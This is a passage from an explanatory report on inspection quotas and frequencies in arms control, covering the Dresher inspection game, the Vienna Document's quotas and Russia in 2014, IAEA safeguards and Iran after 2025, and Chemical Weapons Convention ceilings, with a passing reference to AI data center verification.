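Here C(n, m) is again the number of ways to choose m items from n, and S(n, m) is the sum C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, m). For two periods and one inspection, S(2, 1) = 1 + 2 = 3, which gives −1/3 and 1/3 as before. The table applies the formulas to a year of 12 monthly periods.

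| Inspections a year | Chance of inspecting in January | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | −0.85 |
| 3 | 22% | −0.55 |
| 6 | 41% | −0.18 |
| 9 | 49% | −0.01 |

With three inspections a year, the chance of an inspection rises to 24 percent in February if the inspecting state did not inspect in January and falls to 16 percent if it did. The chance stays below one half until the state has enough inspections left for every remaining month, because an even chance of being caught already cancels the host's expected gain from cheating.

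A heavier penalty lets the inspecting state wait more often, because a smaller risk of an early inspection is enough to deter the host. If the host lost ten times as much by being caught as it gained from an undetected violation, the chance of an inspection in the first period of the two-period game would fall from 1/3 to 1/12.

Von Stengel also shows that the inspecting state's best plan is the same whether the host intends one violation or several, as long as the penalty for each is proportional to the gain. The inspecting state therefore does not need to know how many violations the host plans or whether any have already gone undetected.

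### Announcing the odds in advance

Dresher counted a caught violation as a success for the inspecting state. Michael Maschler later objected that both sides would prefer compliance, since a violation means the treaty has failed to prevent cheating. Suppose a caught violation is half as bad for the inspecting state as a missed one, and the host's scores stay the same. In the two-period game, the host would cheat in the first period with probability 2/3, and a violation would occur in seven cases out of nine.

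Maschler's remedy was for the inspecting state to commit publicly to the odds of an inspection, for instance by spinning a roulette wheel that the host can check. If the chance of inspection is 1/3, or very slightly more, the host gains nothing by cheating while an inspection remains. It cheats only after the inspecting state has used its inspection, which happens one time in three. The inspecting state's average loss falls from 2/3 to 1/3. The commitment has to be binding, because an inspecting state that expects the host to comply would rather save its inspection.

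### What the game leaves out

For arms control, the inspection game's most important assumption is that a violation leaves no trace. Surplus tanks or missiles may stay in place for months, so a December inspection can find what arrived in March. If every violation lasted until the end of the year, the inspecting state could wait until December, though it might then find the weapons too late to respond. The game fits brief violations better, such as an unannounced exercise or a short production run.

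Dresher's inspectors also never miss a violation that is under way or raise a false alarm, and they have no intelligence that makes one month more suspicious than another. Von Stengel suggests replacing the fixed number of periods with a random number of suspicious events. This would be closer to a government's real problem of whether to use an inspection in response to today's satellite image or wait for a more alarming one.

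The game also ends after the last period, whereas most quotas start again in January. A host that cheats in December must finish, or hide the evidence, before the new quota begins. Finally, the game has only one inspecting state, but under some arms control agreements dozens of states draw on the same quota. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces the spread of such models from arms control to auditing and environmental monitoring, where a single authority usually controls all the inspections.

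### The Vienna Document's quotas

The Vienna Document, one of these, is a politically binding agreement among the 57 states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). It covers Central Asia and Europe as far east as the Urals. States must give at least 42 days' notice of military activities involving 9,000 troops or 250 tanks, among other thresholds (Shakirov, 2019, *The Future of the Vienna Document*). The 1999 text, published by the European history archive CVCE (2005), sets separate quotas for two kinds of visit.

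| | Inspections | Evaluation visits |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To see whether a large exercise or troop movement is under way in an area | To check the reported strength of a unit |
| Number a host must accept each year | 3 | 1 for every 60 units or part of 60, up to 15 |
| Most from one state | 1 | One fifth of the quota, or 1 if the quota is below five |
| Monthly limit | None | 2 |
| Minimum notice | 36 hours | 5 days |
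| Longest visit | 48 hours | 12 hours |

A country with 130 units must accept three evaluation visits a year. The inspection quota, by contrast, is three for every country in the zone, so Russia does not have to accept more inspections than Luxembourg.

Evaluation visits are less demanding than CFE inspections. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Guidance for the Implementation of the Vienna Document 1999 and Associated Documents* (2006) explains that they are meant to give a general impression of whether the reported data are valid, not a strict count. A host can put off a visit by declaring a unit unavailable, up to five times a year and for no more than 30 days in total.

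### Why states go early

Under the document, a host must accept the first three valid requests it receives each year and then tell the other 56 states that its quota is full. The document doesn't reserve any of the three inspections for particular states. If ten states want to inspect the same country, and each of the other nine has an even chance of making its request before June, a state that waits until June has a 9 percent chance of finding the quota still open. All ten might prefer to save one of the three inspections for the autumn, but if one state holds back, another can use the inspection instead.

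Routine and urgent visits count against the same annual quota of three. The Joint Chiefs of Staff tell US officials to cite the paragraph that grants the right to inspect as their reason for a request, so a state need not describe any particular suspicion.

Two rules ease the rush to inspect before quotas run out. A team with inspectors from up to three states counts as one inspection, so three inspections can serve nine governments. The limit of two evaluation visits a month also spreads out visits to countries with large armies. Under that limit, a quota of 15 lasts until at least August, though a quota of four can run out in February. NATO coordinates its members' visits but has no authority over states outside the alliance.

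### Russia's quota in March 2014

On 26 February 2014, as the crisis over Crimea grew, Russia announced an exercise with 38,000 soldiers. Lüdeking (2015) explains in *Military Confidence-Building and Conventional Arms Control in Europe* that Russia did not have to give 42 days' notice because it had given the troops themselves no advance warning. Russia also invited no observers, arguing that each part of the exercise was below the threshold that required them.

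Switzerland, Lithuania and Ukraine all inspected Russia in March. On 19 March, before the Ukrainian inspection, the Russian official Sergei Ryzhkov announced that it would be the last of the year under the Vienna Document because the other states had used up the quota (Interfax's *Defense Ministry* (2014)). Itar Tass (2014) reported that the Ukrainian team had two days to search about 13,000 square kilometres of the Belgorod and Kursk regions by road and helicopter for undeclared military activity.

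The three teams found no breach of Russia's arms control commitments. Russia then refused voluntary extra inspections, so it hosted no more for the remaining nine months of 2014. During those months, war spread in eastern Ukraine and governments argued over whether Russia was reinforcing its troops near the border.

The three states' choice may have been reasonable. A large unannounced exercise was a strong reason to inspect, and nobody could have known in March that the need would last all year. In terms of Dresher's game, they used their inspections in the first period because the risk of a violation seemed highest then.

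Ukraine invited far more visits than it had to accept. Shakirov reports that 27 states had taken part in 19 verification activities there by the end of October, compared with 11 states in five activities in Russia. The five activities in Russia probably include evaluation visits, which have their own quota.

A larger quota would not have solved the problem in Crimea. In March, Ukraine invited more than 50 inspectors from over 30 states under the document's provision for voluntary visits. The OSCE (2014) reports that the first group could not get past the checkpoints at Crimea's administrative border. In April, separatists kidnapped an inspection team in the eastern Ukrainian city of Sloviansk.

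More inspections in Russia might have helped, because the disputed troop movements there continued after March. But inspection teams, limited to four people, had no right to enter barracks or look inside military vehicles, and Russia could keep each part of an exercise below a threshold. Shakirov quotes the analyst Johan Engvall, who called the Vienna Document a "fair-weather" tool, too weak for a severe crisis.

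### Proposals to raise the quota

Lüdeking, who co-ordinated OSCE talks on arms control in 2014, proposed larger quotas for both kinds of visit. The proposals also included a separate mechanism that a neutral party, such as the OSCE Secretariat, could use in a crisis, and an obligation to accept requests to verify unusual military activity. The encyclopedia article *Vienna Document* mentions other proposals, from around 2016, for more inspections and independent fact-finding missions.

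Shakirov explains that Russia objected to updating the document without first reaching a wider settlement, including normal military relations with NATO and new talks on conventional forces. Russia also had reason to think that the changes were aimed at its army, since NATO openly wanted more transparency about Russian military activity. Shakirov suggests that Russia could ask for something in return, such as inspections of US missile defence bases in Europe or measures covering navies.

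The quota rules give Russia another reason to refuse a higher limit. Russia can ask to inspect every European member of NATO once a year, while all the allies together can make at most three inspections in Russia. If the limit rose from three to five, NATO could make up to two more inspections in Russia, but Russia could still make only one in each NATO country. The proposal would be easier to defend as reciprocal if it also let a state inspect the same country twice a year.

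The US Delegation to the OSCE regretted that the OSCE states did not reissue the Vienna Document in 2016 or 2021 (*Statement by the Delegation of the United States of America*, 2021). During Russia's military build-ups of April and December 2021, many states tried to use the document's procedure for questioning unusual military activity, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Vienna Document*. This procedure has no annual quota, but Russia had rejected Ukraine's requests in 2014 by denying that the rules covered Russian activities. By 2025 a larger quota would have made no difference in Russia, because EU and NATO members had themselves ruled out military inspections there and in Belarus (Graef, 2025).

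### Remedies and their costs

A treaty could release the quota in portions over the year. If Russia had been required to accept one inspection every four months in 2014, other states would have gained a new one in May and another in September, but only one of the three March visits could have taken place.

Dividing the quota into portions also weakens deterrence when a single state controls the inspections. Suppose that state has four inspections to use over 12 months. Under Dresher's scoring, the chance of an inspection in January is 29 percent if the state can use them at any time, but at most 10 percent if it can make only one each quarter. With the quarterly limit, an inspection in January would leave February and March without inspections, and a host that finds no such gap in the first quarter can wait for one in the next. Portions therefore make more sense where many states compete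 for the same places than in a treaty between two states.

A reserve holds back one or two inspections for a crisis and leaves the rest of the quota available at any time. A treaty between two states needs no rule for this, since each state can hold back its own inspections, although Arthur Dean complained in the test ban talks that this would leave very few to use. With many states, the treaty has to say who may release the reserve. If the host must agree that there is a crisis, it can refuse, and a body that works by consensus may never decide. The release could instead be automatic, for example after any large exercise announced less than 42 days ahead. That rule would have released the reserve in February 2014, but a host could avoid triggering it by dividing an exercise into smaller ones. In a quiet year, the reserve would go unused.

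Letting states carry unused inspections into later years removes the pressure to use them all by December, but it makes the host's burden less predictable. With a quota of 18 and no limit on carry-over, a host that received no inspections for two years could face 54 in the third. Allowing states to carry over at most half of one year's quota would keep the maximum at 27. Carry-over would do little for the Vienna Document, because a state that waits has no inspection reserved for it to carry forward.

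A treaty could also let a state pay for inspections beyond the quota. Under the Vienna Document, the host covers the cost of an inspection, except for the team's travel to and from the country and any vehicles or aircraft it brings. Payment would therefore remove one of the host's objections to extra inspections. But two days of transport and lodging for four people cost little, and a host that fears espionage would still refuse. Rich states could also buy more inspections than poor ones unless the treaty limited the number.

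Neighbours can agree on extra inspections, and the 1999 version of the Vienna Document added a chapter to encourage this. In one year, Ukraine expected up to ten checks under bilateral agreements on border areas, compared with three inspections and two evaluation visits under the Vienna Document (Interfax's *Ukrainian inspectors find no violations at Romanian defense facilities*). Distant states cannot use up these bilateral checks. However, each agreement needs the neighbour's consent, which may be hardest to get from the neighbour a state most wants to inspect.

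Random dates would be the most effective way to prevent a period in which the host knows it will not be inspected. Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could fix an overall frequency of inspection and use a public random draw. With a 25 percent chance each month, a host would receive three inspections a year on average and face the same risk in December as in January, however many visits it had already had. That is slightly better for the inspecting state than the 22 percent chance it can achieve in January with a fixed quota of three.

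A random draw would remove the host's firm ceiling on inspections, leaving about a 5 percent chance of six or more in a year and a 3 percent chance of none. Both sides would need to trust the draw, and the host must not learn the result before the inspectors give notice. Because the draw takes no account of intelligence, inspectors could come in a quiet month and not during a sudden mobilisation. Negotiators could allow one additional inspection a year on a date the inspecting state chooses, but once the state had used it, the timing of any further inspections that year would depend only on the draw.

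## Setting inspection frequency for each facility in IAEA safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sets an inspection frequency for each nuclear facility instead of an annual quota for each country. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons must accept this system, known as safeguards, on all their peaceful nuclear material. Inspectors visit most often where a state could turn the material into a weapon most quickly.

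### How fast material could become a weapon

The IAEA first needs to know how much missing material would matter. Its measure is the significant quantity, the approximate amount with which a state might be able to make one nuclear explosive device. The IAEA safeguards glossary sets this at 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (at least 20 percent uranium-235). For less enriched uranium, the figure is 75 kilograms of uranium-235, equivalent to about ten tonnes of natural uranium. These amounts allow for losses during manufacture.

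Conversion time is how long a state would need to turn nuclear material into the metal parts of a weapon. In its estimates, the IAEA assumes that the state already has the necessary plants, has tested its processes and has made all the non-nuclear parts. It excludes the time needed to transport the material and assemble the weapon. The table lists these estimates alongside the IAEA's timeliness goals for detecting a violation.

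| Material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7 to 10 days | One month |
| The same in unirradiated compounds, such as oxides | 1 to 3 weeks | One month |
| The same in spent reactor fuel | 1 to 3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched and natural uranium | 3 to 12 months | One year |

A store of separated plutonium therefore needs a check 12 times a year, spent fuel four times and fresh low-enriched fuel once.

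The detection-time goals for spent fuel and low-enriched uranium match the longest conversion times for those materials, but the goal for plutonium and highly enriched uranium is longer than any of their conversion times. If a state removed 8 kilograms of plutonium metal the day after a monthly visit, it could finish the metal parts almost three weeks before the inspectors returned. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, a critique of IAEA safeguards, quotes the agency's rule that detection time should match conversion time unless the agency has concluded that a state has no undeclared nuclear activities. By that rule, plutonium metal would need a check about once a week, or 52 a year instead of 12. The IAEA can partly defend the longer interval because few states would be as well prepared as its estimates assume. A frequency rule for AI data centers would need its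 own equivalent of conversion time.

### Ceilings on inspection effort

The host state also wants a limit on how much inspectors do. *INFCIRC/153 (Corrected)*, the IAEA's model for safeguards agreements under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, requires the agency to keep routine inspections to the minimum consistent with effective safeguards and sets a ceiling for each kind of facility (paragraphs 78 to 82).

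Most of the ceilings are set in person-days, not visits. A person-day is a day on which one inspector has access to a facility for up to eight hours, so three inspectors working for four days use 12 person-days. A person-year is 300 person-days.

The ceilings also depend on E, the facility's inventory or annual throughput of material, whichever is greater, measured in "effective kilograms". For plutonium, this is the weight in kilograms. For uranium enriched to 1 percent or more, it is the weight multiplied by the square of the enrichment. A tonne of uranium enriched to 4 percent therefore counts as 1.6 effective kilograms (1,000 × 0.04²), and a tonne enriched to 90 percent counts as 810.

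| Facility | Most routine inspection in a year |
|---|---|
| Any facility with up to 5 effective kilograms | One inspection |
| Reactor or sealed store | 1/6 of a person-year, or 50 person-days |
| Other plant with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5% | 30 × √E person-days, or 450 if that is higher |
| Any other facility | 100 + 0.4 × E person-days |

The ceiling is never below 450, though the agency does not have to use it all. Since 30 × √225 is 450, a plutonium plant with 10 kilograms has the same ceiling as one with 225. Above 225 kilograms, the ceiling rises with the square root of the amount of material, so a plant with four times as much plutonium has only twice the ceiling.

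Suppose a state has six reactors, a sealed store for spent fuel and two fuel plants. One plant processes 500 tonnes of uranium a year at 4 percent enrichment, which is 800 effective kilograms. The other makes fuel containing 900 kilograms of plutonium a year.

| Facilities | Calculation | Ceiling in person-days |
|---|---|---|
| Six reactors | 6 × 50 | 300 |
| Sealed store | 1 × 50 | 50 |
| Uranium fuel plant | 100 + 0.4 × 800 | 420 |
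| Plutonium fuel plant | 30 × √900 | 900 |
| Total | | 1,670 |

The agreement does not fix the total of 1,670 or set a national ceiling like the one the Chemical Weapons Convention sets for some chemical plants. If the state opened two more reactors and a second plutonium plant of the same size, its total would rise to 2,670.

A state can still influence its total by how it arranges its plants. If it doubled the output of its existing plutonium plant instead of building a second one, the ceiling for plutonium would rise to 1,273 person-days, not 1,800. The lower ceiling is reasonable because inspectors can watch one large plant more easily than two smaller ones.

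The ceilings often exceed what the timeliness goals require. Two inspectors who spent two days at a reactor every three months would use only 16 of the 50 person-days. At the plutonium plant, 900 person-days would keep three inspectors on site for 300 days a year.

The agency decides how much inspection to carry out within the ceilings. The model agreement lists factors it should consider, including the form of the material, the quality of the state's own accounting and the rest of the country's nuclear industry. A state that thinks inspectors are concentrating unduly on particular facilities can ask for consultations. Such concentration could happen at reactors because the agreement sets a combined limit by adding up 50 person-days for each reactor and store in the country. A literal reading might let the agency spend 80 person-days at one reactor and 20 at another, although the glossary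 treats 50 as the limit for each.

### Random dates at short notice

The IAEA must normally give at least 24 hours' notice of a routine inspection at a plant with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 percent, and a week's notice elsewhere. Host states under the CFE Treaty got a few hours' notice. Longer notice does less harm when inspectors weigh and count material, because a state that has removed plutonium cannot easily replace it within a week.

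A state could hide missing nuclear material at one facility by borrowing some from another. If inspectors visit one fuel plant in March and another in April, the state can move the same material between the two so that inspectors count it twice. The IAEA can prevent this by inspecting both plants at once or by using short-notice random inspections, which it developed for fuel fabrication plants.

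Under this method, the operator regularly sends records of its receipts, production and shipments to a secure electronic mailbox. The IAEA inspects on a random date at short notice and compares the material on site with the records already in the mailbox. As with the warhead counts under New START, the host must commit to its figures before it knows which ones inspectors will check.

Random dates also give inspectors a chance of catching brief violations. Suppose an operator misuses a plant in a way that leaves evidence for 30 days. If inspectors visited every two months on fixed dates, the operator could start just after one visit, and the evidence would be gone before the next. Six visits a year on random dates would have a 40 percent chance of catching the violation, and 12 would have a 64 percent chance, if inspectors always recognised the evidence.

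Inspections on fixed dates catch anything that lasts longer than the interval between visits, whereas six random visits might all fall in the first half of the year. The model agreement allows a combination of fixed and random inspections. The IAEA may make "a portion" of its routine inspections without notice, on the principle of random sampling, but where practicable it must tell the state the general periods in which to expect inspections.

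At centrifuge plants that enrich uranium to 5 percent or less, inspectors can also enter the centrifuge halls at short notice to look for enrichment above the declared level. The procedure limits what they learn about the centrifuges.

### Cameras and seals between visits

Inspectors do not have to remeasure everything on each visit. After measuring the material in a container, they can close it with a seal that reveals tampering. If the seal is intact months later, they can rely on the earlier measurement. Where staff have to move material, such as at a spent fuel pond, inspectors can use cameras instead. Both methods are meant to maintain "continuity of knowledge", an unbroken record of where the material has been since the last measurement.

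Mayhew and colleagues note that the model agreement of the early 1970s already provided for both cameras and seals. In 2025 the IAEA maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). Where a state lets cameras send data to the agency remotely, inspectors can visit less often and still learn of a problem in time.

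If a camera fails or someone breaks a seal, inspectors have to measure the nuclear material again, and if some is missing, they may not be able to tell when it left. Remote monitoring therefore works only as long as the state keeps letting inspectors in to repair equipment and follow up alarms.

### Iraq's undeclared programme

Before 1991, Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme while under a safeguards agreement that covered all its nuclear material. In its account of how it strengthened safeguards, the IAEA acknowledges that until then it had focused mainly on material and activities that states declared. Inspecting Iraq's declared facilities monthly instead of annually would not have helped inspectors reach the undeclared ones, because frequency rules apply only to declared facilities.

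The IAEA already had the right to request special inspections beyond the routine limits, but it had to consult the state first and needed the state's agreement for access to additional places. OTA blamed the member states for not previously giving the agency the political support or money to search for covert facilities. After Iraq, they gave more political support, but OTA found that they had not provided enough money for the search without harming the agency's other safeguards work.

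In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Model Additional Protocol, an optional agreement under which states declare more of their nuclear activities and allow "complementary access" to more places. Inspectors must normally give 24 hours' notice, or two hours for a building on a site they are already visiting. The protocol sets no quota or frequency for these visits. It bars the IAEA from checking the extra declarations "mechanistically or systematically", so inspectors must either choose places selectively or have a question to resolve.

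### From uniform criteria to state-level approaches

In the late 1980s and early 1990s, the IAEA drew up Safeguards Criteria that set the frequency and thoroughness of checks for each type of facility. The agency assumed that any state might have hidden plants for converting stolen material, so identical reactors had the same inspection schedule in every country.

The Additional Protocol let the agency test that assumption. If the agency finds no sign of diversion or undeclared nuclear activity anywhere in a country with such a protocol, it can draw the "broader conclusion" that all the country's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. It first drew this conclusion in 1999, for one state. Where it has drawn the conclusion, it can inspect some facilities less often. For example, the three-month goal for spent fuel matters most if the state might have a secret plant for extracting the plutonium,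 so a longer interval makes sense once the agency is confident that no such plant exists.

The IAEA later extended this reasoning to other states and called it the state-level concept. Its analysts identify the plausible paths by which a particular state could obtain one significant quantity. For example, a state might secretly reprocess declared spent fuel at a declared facility, then convert the product to metal at a hidden site. The agency sets targets for detecting activity along each path, such as a detection probability within a given time, then decides which checks to make and how often.

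Six factors specific to the state also affect the plan: its legal agreements and the IAEA's past conclusions about it; its nuclear industry and technical capabilities; the quality of its accounting; the IAEA's ability to use methods such as random inspections there; the state's cooperation; and the agency's experience in the country.

Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) conclude in their study of safeguards culture that the changes since 1991 have greatly improved the effectiveness and efficiency of safeguards. A uniform rule is inefficient because it sends most inspectors to the countries with the most plants, even if those countries are open and have few ways of making a weapon undetected. If the agency can safely cut 20 person-days of inspection at each of ten reactors in such a country, it has 200 more for places where it is less certain.

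The objection is that states with the same legal obligations receive different treatment. A government whose reactor has four inspections a year may resent a neighbour whose identical reactor has one. The government cannot easily check whether the difference is fair, because the IAEA keeps each state's approach and annual plan internal. Some factors, especially cooperation, leave room for judgement, so a state in a political dispute with the agency might suspect that extra inspections were a punishment.

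The IAEA responds that the six factors are the complete list, that it assesses them objectively, that its path analysis does not judge a state's intentions, and that the state-level concept gives it no new rights. INFCIRC/153 partly supports this defence, since paragraph 81 has always let the agency consider a state's nuclear industry and accounting, and the inspection ceilings still apply. Differences between states' inspection schedules are easier to justify by technical facts, such as whether a country has a reprocessing plant, than by a state's record of cooperation. Publishing a summary of the reasons for each state's schedule would help, but it could also show a violator where to expect fewer checks.

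Lighter inspection also depends on the broader conclusion being right. If the agency wrongly concludes that a country has no hidden plants, it will visit that country less often when it should have kept to the original intervals.

A larger inequality between states predates the state-level concept. The five countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states do not have to place all their peaceful nuclear material under safeguards. They offer facilities voluntarily, and the IAEA applies safeguards at some of them.

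### The agency's workload

The IAEA reports that in 2024 it carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field, at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations in the 190 states with safeguards agreements in force. In 2025 it carried out nearly 3,000, and the number of states rose to 191. The 2023 totals were similar, and NEI Magazine reports that inspectors spent over 14,000 calendar days on the work that year. That is an average of a little over two activities per location and nearly five days per activity, including travel and rest. By comparison, New START allowed the United States and Russia together at most 36 inspections a year.

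The IAEA's workload is growing because there is more nuclear material and there are more facilities, according to Massimo Aparo, the head of its safeguards department (quoted in NEI Magazine's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*). A frequency rule therefore makes the inspectorate's costs depend on decisions by governments and power companies, whereas a fixed quota lets the inspecting side know its maximum costs in advance.

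Money also limits the IAEA in practice. In an older brochure, the agency acknowledges that funding for safeguards "has not kept pace" with demand and that it has to find more efficient methods. When it assigns inspectors, it adds up the effort planned for every facility and adjusts the total to its available resources. Its budget thus works like a worldwide quota, although no agreement describes it as one.

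### Iran since June 2025

In June 2025 Israel, joined by the United States, bombed Iran's main nuclear sites in a 12-day campaign. Just before the campaign, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent (Kelly 2026, *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*). If all of it were enriched to 60 percent, it would contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Iran has not told the IAEA how much of the stock survived or where it is.

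At the end of July 2025, the IAEA reminded Iran that the agency's timeliness goal for highly enriched uranium was one month, so its check of the stock was already overdue (IAEA, 2026). This is an advantage of a frequency rule over a quota, because the IAEA could point to a particular check that Iran had missed, whereas an unused New START inspection lapsed at the end of the year. But the agency could not make Iran allow the check.

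Iran later accepted procedures, known as the Cairo agreement, for inspecting all its declared facilities. By November 2025, inspectors had returned to many of the facilities that the attacks had not damaged, according to a statement by IAEA head Rafael Grossi (2025). Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that a new war began on 28 February 2026, with further strikes on nuclear facilities. In June, Grossi said that an interim accord between the United States and Iran gave inspectors access, but an Iranian deputy foreign minister had just denied any plan to admit them. Grossi wanted to first check whether the agency's seals were still intact and whether any material was missing.

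Iran says normal inspections are "materially impracticable" while it is under attack, according to the state outlet PressTV's *Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression* (2026). In November it told the IAEA that talks on monitoring could not proceed under military threat (Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is* (2026)). Inspectors face danger at sites that other states have bombed, and Iran has reason to fear that information about surviving material would help its enemies target that material.

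Under the model agreement, if a state decides that unusual circumstances require longer limits on access, it and the agency must promptly make arrangements that still let the agency do its job. New START's exemption clause, which Russia used to close all its sites, imposed no such duty. The IAEA therefore has a stronger legal argument than the United States had, and it insists that Iran cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. In practice, inspectors have still been kept out of the bombed sites, as they were from Russia's.

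By mid-November 2026 inspectors had been unable to visit those sites for 17 months. The agency was also "increasingly concerned" about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025 but has never let the agency inspect, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" at a meeting of the IAEA's board on 19 November.

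In the previous quarter, IAEA inspectors visited only the undamaged Bushehr nuclear power plant (EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026)). Bushehr runs on low-enriched uranium, so the timeliness goal is one year for its fresh fuel and three months for its spent fuel. Inspectors were therefore checking the material that would take Iran longest to turn into a weapon, but could not check the highly enriched uranium, which Iran could convert within weeks if it still had the necessary plants.

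## Combining plant limits with national ceilings under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention limits inspections at individual plants, as IAEA safeguards do, but it also sets a national ceiling for two of its four classes of plant. The convention took effect in 1997 and bans chemical weapons. By July 2023, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) had verified the destruction of every declared stockpile. Most of its inspections are now of the chemical industry, which accounted for 200 of the 229 in 2024 (OPCW 2025).

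Nearly all these plants are civilian. Their owners have trade secrets and production schedules to protect, so companies as well as governments want a limit on visits.

### Four classes of plant

The convention lists chemicals in three schedules. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with few peaceful uses, such as the nerve agent VX and the toxin ricin. Schedule 2 chemicals could be used as weapons or to make them, but also have some commercial uses. Schedule 3 chemicals pose a similar risk, but industry makes them in large quantities. Another category, "other chemical production facilities", covers plants that make organic chemicals not listed in any schedule.

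The inspection rules are in the treaty's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, published on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site.

| Class | How the OPCW chooses plants | Limit for each plant site | National ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | By risk | No fixed number | None |
| Schedule 2 | By risk, after an initial inspection of every site | 2 a year | None |
| Schedule 3 | Weighted random draw | 2 a year | Shared with other facilities |
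| Other facilities | Weighted random draw | 2 a year | Shared with Schedule 3 |

At Schedule 2 sites, inspectors consider the danger of the chemical, the design of the plant and the results of earlier visits. The treaty text reproduced by Acts Online also requires them to choose sites so that nobody can predict exactly when an inspection will come.

A state must declare a site in the "other" class if it made more than 200 tonnes of unlisted organic chemicals in the previous year. The threshold is 30 tonnes for a single chemical containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, which are elements found in nerve agents and mustard gas. Inspections of these plants still start at 200 tonnes. Sites that make only explosives or hydrocarbons are exempt. A computer picks the sites to inspect at random, with weights for an "equitable geographical distribution" and for what the OPCW knows about each plant.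 The annex also provided for a third weight, based on proposals by governments, but left them to agree later on how it would work.

Inspections in this class are light. The host gets at least five days' notice, and a visit lasts no more than 24 hours unless both sides agree to extend it. The host can manage access to the plant, and inspectors see records only if the host agrees that the records would help the inspection.

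### How the national ceiling works

The ceiling on inspections in a calendar year is:

3 + 5% of the country's declared plant sites, or 20, whichever is lower

The national ceiling covers only Schedule 3 sites and other facilities, taken together. The rules for Schedule 3, reproduced by FAS, set the same combined limit, and United States regulations from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2021) simply give it as 20. Inspections of Schedule 1 and Schedule 2 plants don't count toward the ceiling, so a country can receive more than 20 industry inspections in a year. India received as many as 27, according to a chart by NACWC, its national authority for the convention.

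| Plant sites | 3 + 5% | Ceiling | Share of sites inspected at the ceiling | Average wait between visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 4 | 20% | 5 years |
| 200 | 13 | 13 | 6.5% | 15 years |
| 340 | 20 | 20 | 5.9% | 17 years |
| 1,000 | 53 | 20 | 2% | 50 years |

The fixed three inspections allow several visits even in a country with few plants. As the industry grows, coverage falls towards 6 percent, and beyond 340 sites the number of inspections stops rising. A plant secretly making a banned chemical would have a 20 percent chance of being inspected in a given year in the smallest country and a 2 percent chance in the largest. A CFE-style quota of 15 percent would allow 150 inspections in the largest country instead of 20.

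The limit of two inspections a year at each site reduces the total only for a country with a single site, which could receive two inspections instead of the three allowed by the national formula. A country with 20 sites could receive 40 inspections under the site limit alone, but its national ceiling is four. In countries with more than one site, the site limit protects individual companies. In the country with 20 sites, for example, inspectors could make at most two of their four visits to the same factory.

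The annex defines a plant site as one or more plants in one place under a single operational control, including shared offices, laboratories and warehouses. A large complex with ten plants therefore counts once. If ten companies bought one plant each, the complex would probably count as ten sites, but the ceiling would rise by less than half an inspection. The CFE Treaty gave states a stronger incentive to manipulate their count of units, because seven fewer units meant about one fewer inspection. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state would have to declare 20 fewer sites to avoid one inspection, and a country with well over 340 sites would gain nothing by doing so.

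### What the OPCW carries out

The ceilings limit the number of inspections but do not guarantee a minimum. When member states approve the OPCW's budget, they decide how many industry inspections to fund. The organisation carried out 241 a year from 2015 to 2019, but 82 in 2020 and 80 in 2021, during the coronavirus pandemic. The number rose to 160 in 2022, 196 in 2023 and 200 in 2024.

In 2024, 80 countries had plants open to inspection. If each had at least two sites in the classes under the ceiling, the ceilings would have allowed at least 240 inspections of those classes, but the OPCW carried out 147. The budget therefore restricts the worldwide total more than the treaty does, although the ceiling may still be the tighter limit in the countries with the most plants.

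| Class | Sites open to inspection | Inspected in 2024 | Share | Average wait | Inspector days per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 11 | 39% | 2.5 years | 21 |
| Schedule 2 | 229 | 42 | 18% | 5.5 years | 18 |
| Schedule 3 | 374 | 10 | 3% | 37 years | 10 |
| Other facilities | 4,441 | 137 | 3% | 32 years | 8 |

The average wait for an inspection is the number of sites divided by the number of inspections per year. If the OPCW returned to 241 inspections a year and used all 41 extra inspections on other facilities, the average wait for those facilities would fall from 32 years to 25.

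The annex allows up to two inspections a year at a Schedule 2 site, or 20 in a decade. It does not contain the limit of three regular inspections in ten years that Mayhew and colleagues attribute to the convention. That figure does not match practice either. At the 2024 rate, Schedule 1 facilities would receive about four inspections in ten years, and the other classes would average fewer than three. Schedule 2 sites would receive about two. If every plant in the "other" class had the same chance of selection each year, 73 percent would go ten years without a visit.

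In practice, sites have unequal chances of selection. Some fall into more than one class, and the OPCW treats a Schedule 3 or "other" site as already inspected if inspectors have visited it under the rules for another class. This lowers the site's chance of selection and spreads visits over more plants. Managers who have just hosted an inspection can also expect a longer break before the next one.

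To save on travel, inspectors often visit several plants on one trip. In 2024 they made 54 such trips, 42 of them within a single country.

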